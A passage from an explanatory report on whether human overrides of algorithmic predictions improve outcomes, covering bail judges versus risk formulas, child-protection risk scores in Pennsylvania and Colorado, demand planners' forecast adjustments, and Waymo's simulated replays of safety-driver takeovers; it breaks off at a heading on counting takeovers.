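On these figures, the judges jailed people who were safer than those they released. But because the detained group is small, any error in the 14.7% causes a larger error in the 9%. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, so the detained may have been slightly riskier than the released.

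Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. But it would have raised the number of incidents from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

The weakest part of the method is the extended line, since no judge released every defendant. To test it, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and calculated bounds for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the formula. When the researchers replaced the city's simple point system with a machine-learning model, the share rose to 95%.

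### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. This suggests that the differences between judges were mostly real. These differences were only weakly related to how often a judge overrode the formula, or to the judge's experience, politics, race or gender. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

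The weaker and better judges treated the facts in the formula almost identically but used other information differently. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges were also less likely to release unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

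The better judges are harder to learn from for two reasons. The researchers put judges in this group if their estimated chance of being worse than the formula was below 90%, so it probably includes some who were worse. Judges in the group were also more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol treatment, and less likely to require money bail. If supervision makes people more likely to appear in court, part of these judges' success came from ordering it rather than from choosing the right people to release.

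A study from Texas confirms that information missing from the data changes judges' decisions. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted simple decision rules to the bail rulings of 21 magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston. Depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of rulings matched none of the well-fitting rules. The researchers read the files for a sample of these rulings and found that each involved a recording error, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. The findings do not show whether such details improved the decisions.

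Manchanda and colleagues also matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate gave the same ruling 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. This much disagreement makes it possible to learn from a rota of judges, but it also means that a defendant's ruling can depend on which magistrate hears the case.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence in favour of a judge comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a team led by Kosuke Imai and James Greiner of Harvard ran a randomised trial of the PSA. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a single judge saw the PSA's recommendation in a random half of cases. The judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signature. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, so requiring it isn't the same as detaining them.

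Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge more lenient than the formula | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the formula | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

A Harvard news article with the same title, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports that the judge rejected the AI's recommendations in just over 30% of cases. But that figure comes from cases where the judge never saw the recommendation, so those disagreements weren't overrides. When the judge did see it, the override rate was 24.5%.

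Selective labels affect this trial too, because nobody can see how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Randomisation solves part of the problem, because both halves of the trial contain roughly the same number of people who would behave well if released this way. Suppose that number is 750. If the judge releases 600 of them without the recommendation and 620 with it, needless bail falls from 150 people to 130. Researchers can calculate this drop of 20 without knowing the total of 750.

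By this method, showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. The researchers also found no clear sign that, in cases where the formula recommended cash bail, the judge got better at picking which recommendations to reject.

Comparing the judge with the formula alone is harder because the formula never decided a case. The missing outcomes affect the comparison only for defendants who got cash bail from the judge but whom the formula would have released, 9.4% of the cases with the recommendation hidden. Each of them counts as an error by either the judge or the formula, so the difference between their error rates could fall anywhere in a range of almost 19 percentage points. The researchers narrowed this range by combining both halves of the trial.

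Even so, the formula clearly imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. The formula also made more errors overall when the researchers counted only new violent crime as misconduct. They had Llama 3, an older language model, decide the same cases, and it was too harsh as well. Greiner's explanation in the Harvard article is that the PSA "had been set to be too harsh", which recalibration could fix.

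The measure of accuracy favours whoever requires bail less often, at least when misconduct is rare. The formula recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants and the judge required it for about 25%, but only 5% went on to commit a violent crime. Unless cash bail prevented a great deal of violence, the judge was wrong at least 20% of the time, while releasing everyone on a signature would have been wrong about 5% of the time. Never requiring bail would have been more accurate than both the judge and the formula, just as dismissing every warning would have been more accurate than the officers at NORAD.

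### How the same formula can win and lose

One formula could produce both studies' results, even though they seem to contradict each other. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 defendants would get into trouble if released.

| | Detained | Needlessly detained | Released and get into trouble | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 170 | 120 | 290 |
| Formula with its own cutoff | 360 | 230 | 70 | 300 |
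| Formula detaining as many as the judge | 250 | 150 | 100 | 250 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a judge with a formula that used its own cutoff. By that comparison, the judge does better on the numbers in the table, with 290 errors to the formula's 300. Angelova and colleagues set the formula to release as many people as the judge did, and by that comparison the formula does much better. The formula in the table is better than the judge at telling who is risky, but its cutoff is too low.

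The result also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a needless detention is half as bad as releasing someone who gets into trouble, the judge's total falls to 205 and the formula's, with its own cutoff, to 185. The totals are equal when a needless detention is 0.83 times as bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this calculation for Dane County. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35, so someone could consider a violent crime almost three times as bad as needless bail and still prefer the judge. The formula was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

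When judges and the formula detain the same number of people, it no longer matters how the two kinds of error are weighted. Each additional risky person the formula detains replaces a safe one, so both kinds of error fall together. The equal-rate comparison is therefore the better test of how well each predicts misconduct, while the Wisconsin comparison better shows what would happen if a county always followed its existing formula.

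Dane County also used a different formula, and the trial had only one judge, who may have resembled the 10% of judges who beat the formula in the mid-Atlantic city. The trial's main comparison doesn't hold the rate of cash bail constant, so it can't show whether this judge assessed risk better or was only more lenient.

### Other courts and newer methods

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between judges and algorithms have had mixed results, and that introducing risk scores has so far had modest effects at most. They found that judges often override the scores, but found limited evidence on when overrides help.

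The study most favourable to algorithms in their review is by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who used the random assignment of cases in New York City. Their simulations suggest that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Most of this crime was missed court dates. Judges did especially badly with the riskiest defendants, often releasing them if the current charge was minor.

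Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is much lower than the 90% in Angelova and colleagues' study, but it is a minimum, and the two studies used different cities and tests. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes improved results. Whether replacing all their decisions also improved results depended on the relative weight given to crime and detention. This supports limiting discretion in particular kinds of case before abolishing it, if a court can identify those kinds of case.

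Statisticians are also studying how much they can conclude without filling in the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask when the data prove that an algorithm could be more accurate for two groups without treating them less equally. If the data show that the current algorithm can be improved, their method constructs one that is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

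Analysts can get more precise answers by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the detained would have behaved like the released. This assumption fails when a judge acts on a threat that nobody entered in the database. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 draft contains the theory but no results from real courts yet, and it evaluates algorithms rather than individual judges' overrides.

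### What else a judge might weigh

Judges could object that they aren't only trying to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. A judge might detain one defendant but release a single parent who is slightly riskier, because jail would do more damage to the parent's family. A score based on misconduct would treat this choice as a mistake.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the objection has little legal force. The law there lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and the court explicitly tells them so. Judges may still care about other things, so the researchers ran several checks. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the formula. They also compared judges with the formula within groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge. If judges were more lenient towards one of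 these groups, comparisons within groups should have made them look better. In each group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the formula.

Fairness between races doesn't justify most of the judges' decisions either. Among defendants equally likely to get into trouble, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the formula did. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others were not giving up accuracy to be fair. None of these checks deals directly with the single parent, but Kleinberg and colleagues accounted for defendants' jobs and marital status in New York, and their results held.

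Rearrest is also a poor measure of crime, since many crimes go unreported and the number of arrests depends on the police. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust missed court dates more, because courts can record them directly. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates.

Another problem is that acting on a correct prediction may not prevent a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would have committed a crime if released on a signature. Some of these people would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. If a judge overrode the formula to impose bail on one of them, the researchers would count the decision as correct even though the override was useless. They acknowledge this limitation and say that removing it would require stronger assumptions.

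The objection is much stronger for sentencing, where judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that defendants' age, marital status and employment were each associated with more lenient departures from the score's advice. Some of that may have been reasonable mercy. The departures also led to longer sentences for Black defendants, which is much harder to defend as a legitimate aim that the formula left out.

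## Child-protection workers who override risk scores

The judge studies had to work around outcomes that courts can't observe. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers could identify a formula's mistakes more directly. A software fault had caused child-protection workers to see thousands of wrong risk scores, and the researchers knew what the scores should have been.

Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues write in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* that American child-protection agencies receive more than 3.6 million reports a year, and that each jurisdiction screens them in its own way. In Allegheny County, a call worker hears the allegation, looks through the family's records and decides whether to send an investigator. Those records contain hundreds of pieces of information, so in August 2016 the county introduced a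 formula that condenses them into a score.

For each child in the report, the formula estimates the chance that the county will place the child in foster care and the chance that someone will report the child again. It converts both to a scale from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child. If a child scores at least 18 for foster care, the screen also shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. Closing a flagged report without investigating is clearly an override. Without a flag, the score comes with no recommendation, so it is harder to say when a worker has overridden it.

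### Thousands of wrong scores

The fault made database queries return zeros in place of real information about the family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. A longer analysis by the same team, published under the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), covers 10,946 reports up to December 2017. Only 22% of those scores were exactly right, while 53% were too low and 24% were too high. Most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. But the fault hid the flag on 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had one, and put a flag on 41 that should not have had one.

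Workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the wrong ones by not investigating the report. With only about 41 wrong flags, this difference could easily be due to chance. The second paper also suggests that wrong flags had some influence. Compared with similar unflagged reports, wrongly flagged ones seemed more likely to be investigated and, once investigated, less likely to lead to help for the family. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for significance. Workers may have overridden wrong flags more often than right ones and still have followed them too often.

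The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger. When workers saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of underscored reports led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

This doesn't prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who never looked at the score would have produced the same pattern, because a child with a higher true score probably also has more worrying records. Workers did respond to the tool, however. After it arrived, they investigated 77% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. Surprisingly, the rate for reports that deserved a flag was about the same whether or not the fault had hidden it. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most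 of the reports with hidden flags still had fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history.

The fault also didn't affect reports at random. Among reports with the same true score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A lower displayed score is very unlikely to have made workers more worried, so these families were probably in more trouble than the true score indicated. The investigations support this, since their odds of leading to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. Workers were right to pursue these reports, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of their success came from correcting the score.

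Even the true score can be wrong about a child, because it is only what the formula would have shown without the fault. The check on services covers only families that workers chose to investigate, so it is still subject to selective labels and misses any child whose report they wrongly closed.

Workers could compensate for the fault because they had heard the call and the correct records were still in the county's database. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer workers would do as well. Similarly, American officers rejected the false missile displays of 1979 and 1980 because they could check them against the sensors.

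The workers' decisions also produced a smaller racial gap than the scores alone would have. They investigated 62% of reports involving a Black child and 53% of the others. If the county had investigated the highest-scoring reports, at the same overall rate, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. This calculation uses the faulty scores, though, so it doesn't show how the workers would compare with a formula that worked properly.

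De-Arteaga and colleagues say that faults like this one are common but that organisations rarely disclose them. Researchers therefore probably never see most overrides of faulty scores.

### Showing the score for half the families

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly assigned whether social workers in a large Colorado county could see each family's score. This avoided the problem of a fault affecting some families more than others. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

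In this county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The score was based on the family's past, not the new allegation. It came with no flag or recommendation, and teams were free to ignore it. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

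Random assignment made the two groups of children similar at the start, so a later difference between them measures the combined effect of every deferral and override that the score led to. Nobody has to decide which individual decisions were right, but the trial can't identify any single override as a rescue.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The table lists the six kinds of visit they counted. The last column is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

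| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the score | Change with the score | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six fell, though none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. When Grimon and Mills combined them into one index of harm, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. The largest improvement was among the worst-off children. The share of children in the top 1% of the index fell by 60% (p = 0.004).

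The experiment is fairly good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way to combine them, and they had not planned the test of the top 1%. A simple count of separate visits fell by 13% (p = 0.10). Programming mistakes also overwrote some of the random assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children, and another 80 moved out of the group without scores during the trial.

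### Better outcomes without following the score

Teams investigated about 30% of children in both groups, and this rate barely rose with the score in either group. The score therefore did not lead teams to investigate more families or to concentrate on those with high scores, although it did predict later harm. These results do not explain why children did better if the teams weren't following the score.

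Grimon and Mills conclude that something else made the teams better at choosing whom to investigate. Their main evidence is that the children whom the teams chose not to investigate were 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index if the team could see the score. None of these children were investigated, so the teams had probably become better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the group without. The agency did not give investigators the scores, so the scores probably didn't make them look harder for injuries.

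The numbers fit this explanation only if investigations were very effective. If the 70% of children whom teams did not investigate were safer by 0.06, the 30% they did investigate must have been in more danger by about 0.14, because the trial's two groups began with the same average risk. For harm to fall by 0.05 across all children, the investigations must have removed slightly more than all of that extra danger. The estimates are rough, and a smaller true benefit would be easier to explain.

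Teams had good reasons not to follow the score. It predicted how much danger a child was in, but teams also had to consider whether another investigation would help. The agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year. State law also required investigations of some allegations and ruled them out for others, whatever the score.

The teams' notes suggest that the score changed what they discussed. When teams saw the score, they were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" or "previous". Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. The score may have left teams more time to discuss the current allegation by quickly summarizing the family's past. The researchers can't rule out that seeing any number would have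 reminded teams to consider the family's history.

This complicates scoring overrides one by one. An auditor who counted how often teams acted against a high score would have found almost no change after they started using the tool, and might have concluded that it was useless.

### Letting the algorithm decide

The law did not allow a third group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in one. They ranked the children in the group without scores by the risk score that teams had not seen, and assumed that the agency investigated the top 30%. The table shows how they filled in the outcomes. The percentages are rough and assume that the teams' choices were unrelated to the score, which the flat investigation rates suggest is nearly true.

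| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Outcome known (about 9% of children) | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation (about 21%) |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred (about 21%) | Outcome known (about 49%) |

The assumptions strongly favour the algorithm. They imply that it moves investigations from children who aren't harmed by losing them to children who benefit. The algorithm therefore can't do worse than teams without the score, so the exercise can't show which is better.

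The comparison with teams that had the score is more useful. The researchers assumed a range of benefits for each investigation, but never let a child's harm fall below the level for no hospital visits. The teams did slightly better than the algorithm's best case as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap between children whom the agency removed and the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore a little too strong, since the algorithm may have done as well under these generous assumptions.

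A better algorithm might also outperform the teams. Grimon and Mills tested a rule, impossible in practice, that used hindsight to investigate the 30% of children who later suffered the most harm. It outperformed the teams if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, again assuming that dropping an investigation harmed nobody.

Another exercise tested whether teams should have relied on the score a little more, for instance by having to investigate the highest-scoring children. When teams could not see the score, children who would have scored 20 but were not investigated went on to have almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. A mandatory rule might have helped many of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so the rule could have prevented much less harm. The probability of a drop this large by chance was 0.07. These figures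 measure only how much harm occurred, and investigations would not have prevented all of it.

Following the algorithm alone would also have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams carried out without it. Grimon and Mills found no sign that following it alone would have reduced harm to those children more than the teams did with the score.

### What the outcomes miss

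Hospital records leave out abuse and neglect that never lead to a visit, and they include ordinary accidents. Visits could also fall because frightened parents avoid doctors, but this is less likely because total hospital visits hardly changed in the trial. The agency's own records don't clearly confirm the improvement. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in new reports about the same children or in removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

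Foster care, which both formulas try to predict, is an even less reliable measure. Some children are in danger but need help at home rather than removal. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) found reports that call workers treated as high-risk but a model trained on foster placements did not. They also note that a home visit can make a child safer. An investigation that prevented a removal could then look unnecessary.

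Removals also depend on workers' opinions. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* cites research in which a worker's opinion of the risk may explain most of the variation in which children are removed. A formula trained on removals then partly learns to predict workers' decisions, which makes it a poor standard for judging those decisions. Allegheny's data on services have a similar weakness, because a social worker decides whether a family needs services.

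Neither study measures any harm an investigation does to the family. Investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and about 37% of American children go through one before adulthood. In Colorado the overall number of investigations did not change, so the benefit didn't come from visiting more homes. But a worker who overrides a high score and spares a family a needless visit has done some good that won't appear in hospital records.

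### Another county with a similar tool

The Colorado county was richer and whiter than the United States as a whole, and it investigated 30% of reports, compared with a national average of about 50%. Its teams made decisions together, while in Allegheny a single call worker decided unless a flag required a supervisor's approval. Either difference could affect how people use a score.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. They analysed transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports, some with a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for example by saying the algorithm gave too much weight to the past. The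 researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

The larger trial in Douglas County found modest effects, which Eiermann and colleagues attribute partly to this habit of discounting scores. Grimon and Mills point out that the pandemic disrupted that trial and that it was too small to measure effects on children. The transcripts don't contradict Grimon and Mills's own findings either, because if a score helps mainly by directing a team's attention to the right questions, it can help without anyone in the meeting saying that it changed their mind.

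## Sales forecasts and self-driving tests, where the alternative can be computed

The Colorado trial suggested that seeing a risk score helped children, but it couldn't show whether any single override helped. Sales forecasters can score overrides one at a time. Software predicts how many units of a product a company will sell next month, and an employee called a demand planner may change the figure. The company stores the software's original figure, which is what the forecast would have been without the planner, so it can compare both numbers with the month's actual sales.

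### Scoring a changed forecast

Forecasters call the score forecast value added. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system, defines it as the error before the change minus the error after it. If S is the software's forecast, F the planner's final forecast and A the actual sales, the value added is

|S − A| − |F − A|

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a planner who raises a forecast from 600 units to 650. The company then sells 580. The first row of the table scores that override, and the other rows use invented sales figures.

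| Actual sales | Software's error | Planner's error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| 610 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| 625 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 640 | 40 | 10 | +30 |

The override helps only if sales are closer to the planner's figure than to the software's, which here means above 625. If sales are 610, the planner was right that the software's forecast was too low, but the override still made the forecast less accurate.

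Luck affects all of these scores, so a single bad month is weak evidence about a planner's judgment. An average over thousands of forecasts is much more reliable. Comparing individual planners is still risky because a company may give the difficult cases to particular people, as *Phorecaster365* warns.

### Sixty thousand forecasts from four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) used more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies to compare accuracy before and after adjustment. The companies were a drug maker, a food maker, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

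Planners adjusted only 19% of the 66,068 forecasts in the data, so the 75% average that Fildes and Goodwin report can't be the share of all forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives shares of 61% to 92% at the manufacturers and 8% to 14% for the retailer's two groups of products. The overall share is low because the retailer supplied most of the data.

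The 2006 version also has the most detailed results. This table covers the manufacturers' adjusted forecasts, with errors as a percentage of actual sales.

| | Forecasts raised (4,013) | Forecasts lowered (3,392) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, software | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error, after adjustment | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error, software | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error, after adjustment | 17.6% | 15.7% |
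| Adjusted in the wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% |

Raising forecasts increased the average error but reduced the median error. A minority of very bad increases therefore caused most of the added error, much as a small share of wrong overrides can cause most of the harm from dismissed drug alerts. Fildes and Goodwin blame the forecasters' optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

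They report that adjustments reduced the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on raising forecasts, with lowering still allowed, would have increased this gain to more than 20 points. The 3.6 points match the table, but the 20 points appear to be the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the gain from such a ban would have been about 9 points, which is still a large improvement.

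The size of an adjustment is a less useful basis for a rule. Among raised forecasts, the larger half of the adjustments went in the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a big change takes nerve, so planners make one only when they have good information. But when Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on the smaller half of adjustments, using data they had held back, accuracy did not improve. For the manufacturers' lowered forecasts, where many small cuts had been in the right direction but not large enough, the ban increased the average error from 29.8% to 36.0%.

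### What the planners were trying to predict

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the average error doubled from 32% to 65%. But they were often entering how much stock to hold, not how much they expected to sell. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. The score counted this as a mistake, just as a score based on misconduct would penalise a judge who also considered a defendant's children. This only partly excuses the planners, because they called these numbers forecasts and had never worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for.

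The retailer's data also show how much a score depends on the alternative. When its planners lowered a forecast, they cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, an excellent result compared with the software. But assuming that each week's sales would match the last, which requires neither planners nor software, would have given a lower error of 24.5%.

### Planners and machine learning

Newer studies are less favourable to planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2024), Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, although such information is the main reason to let planners adjust forecasts. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

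Machine learning has not obviously changed this. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a study of 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European grocery retailer. On average, planners' changes did not make these forecasts more accurate, and over-optimism was again a problem.

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combines two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with AI. People made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from an AI than after equally poor forecasts from a traditional model. They also adjusted less as the software improved. That is sensible, but the number and size of the adjustments don't show whether the ones people still made produced more accurate forecasts.

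Better records of planners' reasons would help separate useful information from guesswork. Fildes and Goodwin cite a survey in which 69% of companies claimed to record a reason for each change, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes letting a language model make the revisions and give evidence for each one. Analysts could then check which kinds of evidence improve forecasts, although the overrides would no longer be human.

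### When the forecast changes the sales

All these scores assume that sales would have been the same whichever forecast the company had used. This is often false, because companies use forecasts to decide how much to stock. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) notes that consumption data may not reflect real demand when supplies run out.

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 units and a planner lowers the figure to 500. The shop orders 500, customers want 620, and the shop sells out. Its records show sales of 500, so the planner appears to have been exactly right and the software 100 units too high. Measured against what customers wanted, the software was off by 20 and the planner by 120. The value added by the planner's change is therefore −100 units, although the shop's records show it as +100.

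This could explain part of the advantage of lowering forecasts, if the companies sometimes ran out of stock. A raised forecast can also cause the sales it predicts, when a shop with too much stock cuts the price to clear it.

An experiment can avoid the problem by comparing profits instead of forecast errors. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele describe such an experiment at a spare-parts chain in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. The chain's merchants could override the forecasts used by a stock-management algorithm for some products but not for others. Allowing overrides increased profits by 4.92% on average.

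Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The fifth of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for 97% of the net gain from overrides. In three of the four lowest-earning tenths, overrides seem to have reduced profits. A company could therefore keep nearly all of the benefit while letting merchants review far fewer products.

The appendix also tests whether the merchants knew something the software did not. Let ε be the software's error and η the merchant's change. The variance of the final error is then

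var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

If the merchants had been guessing, their changes would have added 2,361 to the variance. But the changes tended to offset the software's errors, and this removed 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,768. This is better evidence of useful knowledge than Fildes and colleagues found across their six studies, though some of that knowledge may have been about predictable faults in this algorithm that better software could fix.

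### Replaying a driver's takeover

Self-driving tests present a harder problem, because a takeover interrupts the software. When a safety driver takes the wheel, the car follows the human's path, and engineers have to estimate the path it would otherwise have taken. They start from a takeover that happened on the road, whereas flight-simulator studies stage a failure for several crews.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the self-driving company Waymo simulates what its car would have done if the human had not taken over. Engineers give a simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. They then run the version of the driving software that was in the car. A newer version might do better, but the comparison would be misleading because engineers had used these same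 takeovers to improve it.

The simulator next checks whether the simulated car occupies the same space as another road user in the recording. Even if it does, a real collision might not have happened, because the people in the recording were reacting to the human driver. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to keep the car moving. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the simulated car slows down and the recorded car behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

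When the simulated car overlaps with another road user, Waymo replaces that road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a crash. The model includes a reaction time and limits on how hard a person can brake or steer. If the two still collide, engineers estimate how severe the impact would have been.

Waymo's 2020 results cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

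| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Possible light injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Possible light injury, airbag in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In two of the 29 simulated cases, the vehicles actually touched after the driver took over, but the replay predicted a harder impact without the takeover. If the simulations are right, safety drivers prevented 27 of 47 contacts and made two others milder. Schwall and colleagues attribute nearly all the contacts at least partly to mistakes by other road users. A takeover is just as valuable when someone else is at fault, because the driver still avoided the crash.

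More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the replay. Since 29 did, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one about every 210 miles. Nearly all of them prevented no collision, but they did little harm, and a driver who waited to be sure would have prevented fewer crashes.

### Who controls the simulation

Waymo wrote the driving software, built the model of other road users and decided which results to publish. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the takeovers with different assumptions. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses and call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

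The published results use a single response for each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary. Suppose that in each of 100 takeovers, one following driver in five would have braked too late. A model with a typical reaction time would predict no collisions without the takeovers, although the takeovers would have prevented about 20. A model of a slow driver would predict 100. Waymo says it considers a range of human behaviour in its development work, and publishing that range would make the results much easier to judge.

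Engineers also have to make assumptions about how particular people would react. In one case, a car in the wrong lane was coming towards the Waymo vehicle late at night. The simulated Waymo stopped, but the engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the replay ended in a crash at 29 miles per hour. This assumption made Waymo's results look worse, which is some evidence of good faith, but a different assumption could have removed one of the most serious events from the table.

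Driving without a safety driver provides a rough check on the simulated total. The 2020 figures imply about 7.6 contacts per million miles, actual and simulated combined. Victor, Kusano and colleagues later reported 20 contacts in Waymo's first million miles with nobody at the wheel, more than twice that rate. Nine of the 20 caused no damage. Some of the driving was in California, and the difference may come from busier streets or new software. The difference is still a reason not to treat the simulated total as a forecast of contacts without safety drivers.

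### Counting takeovers

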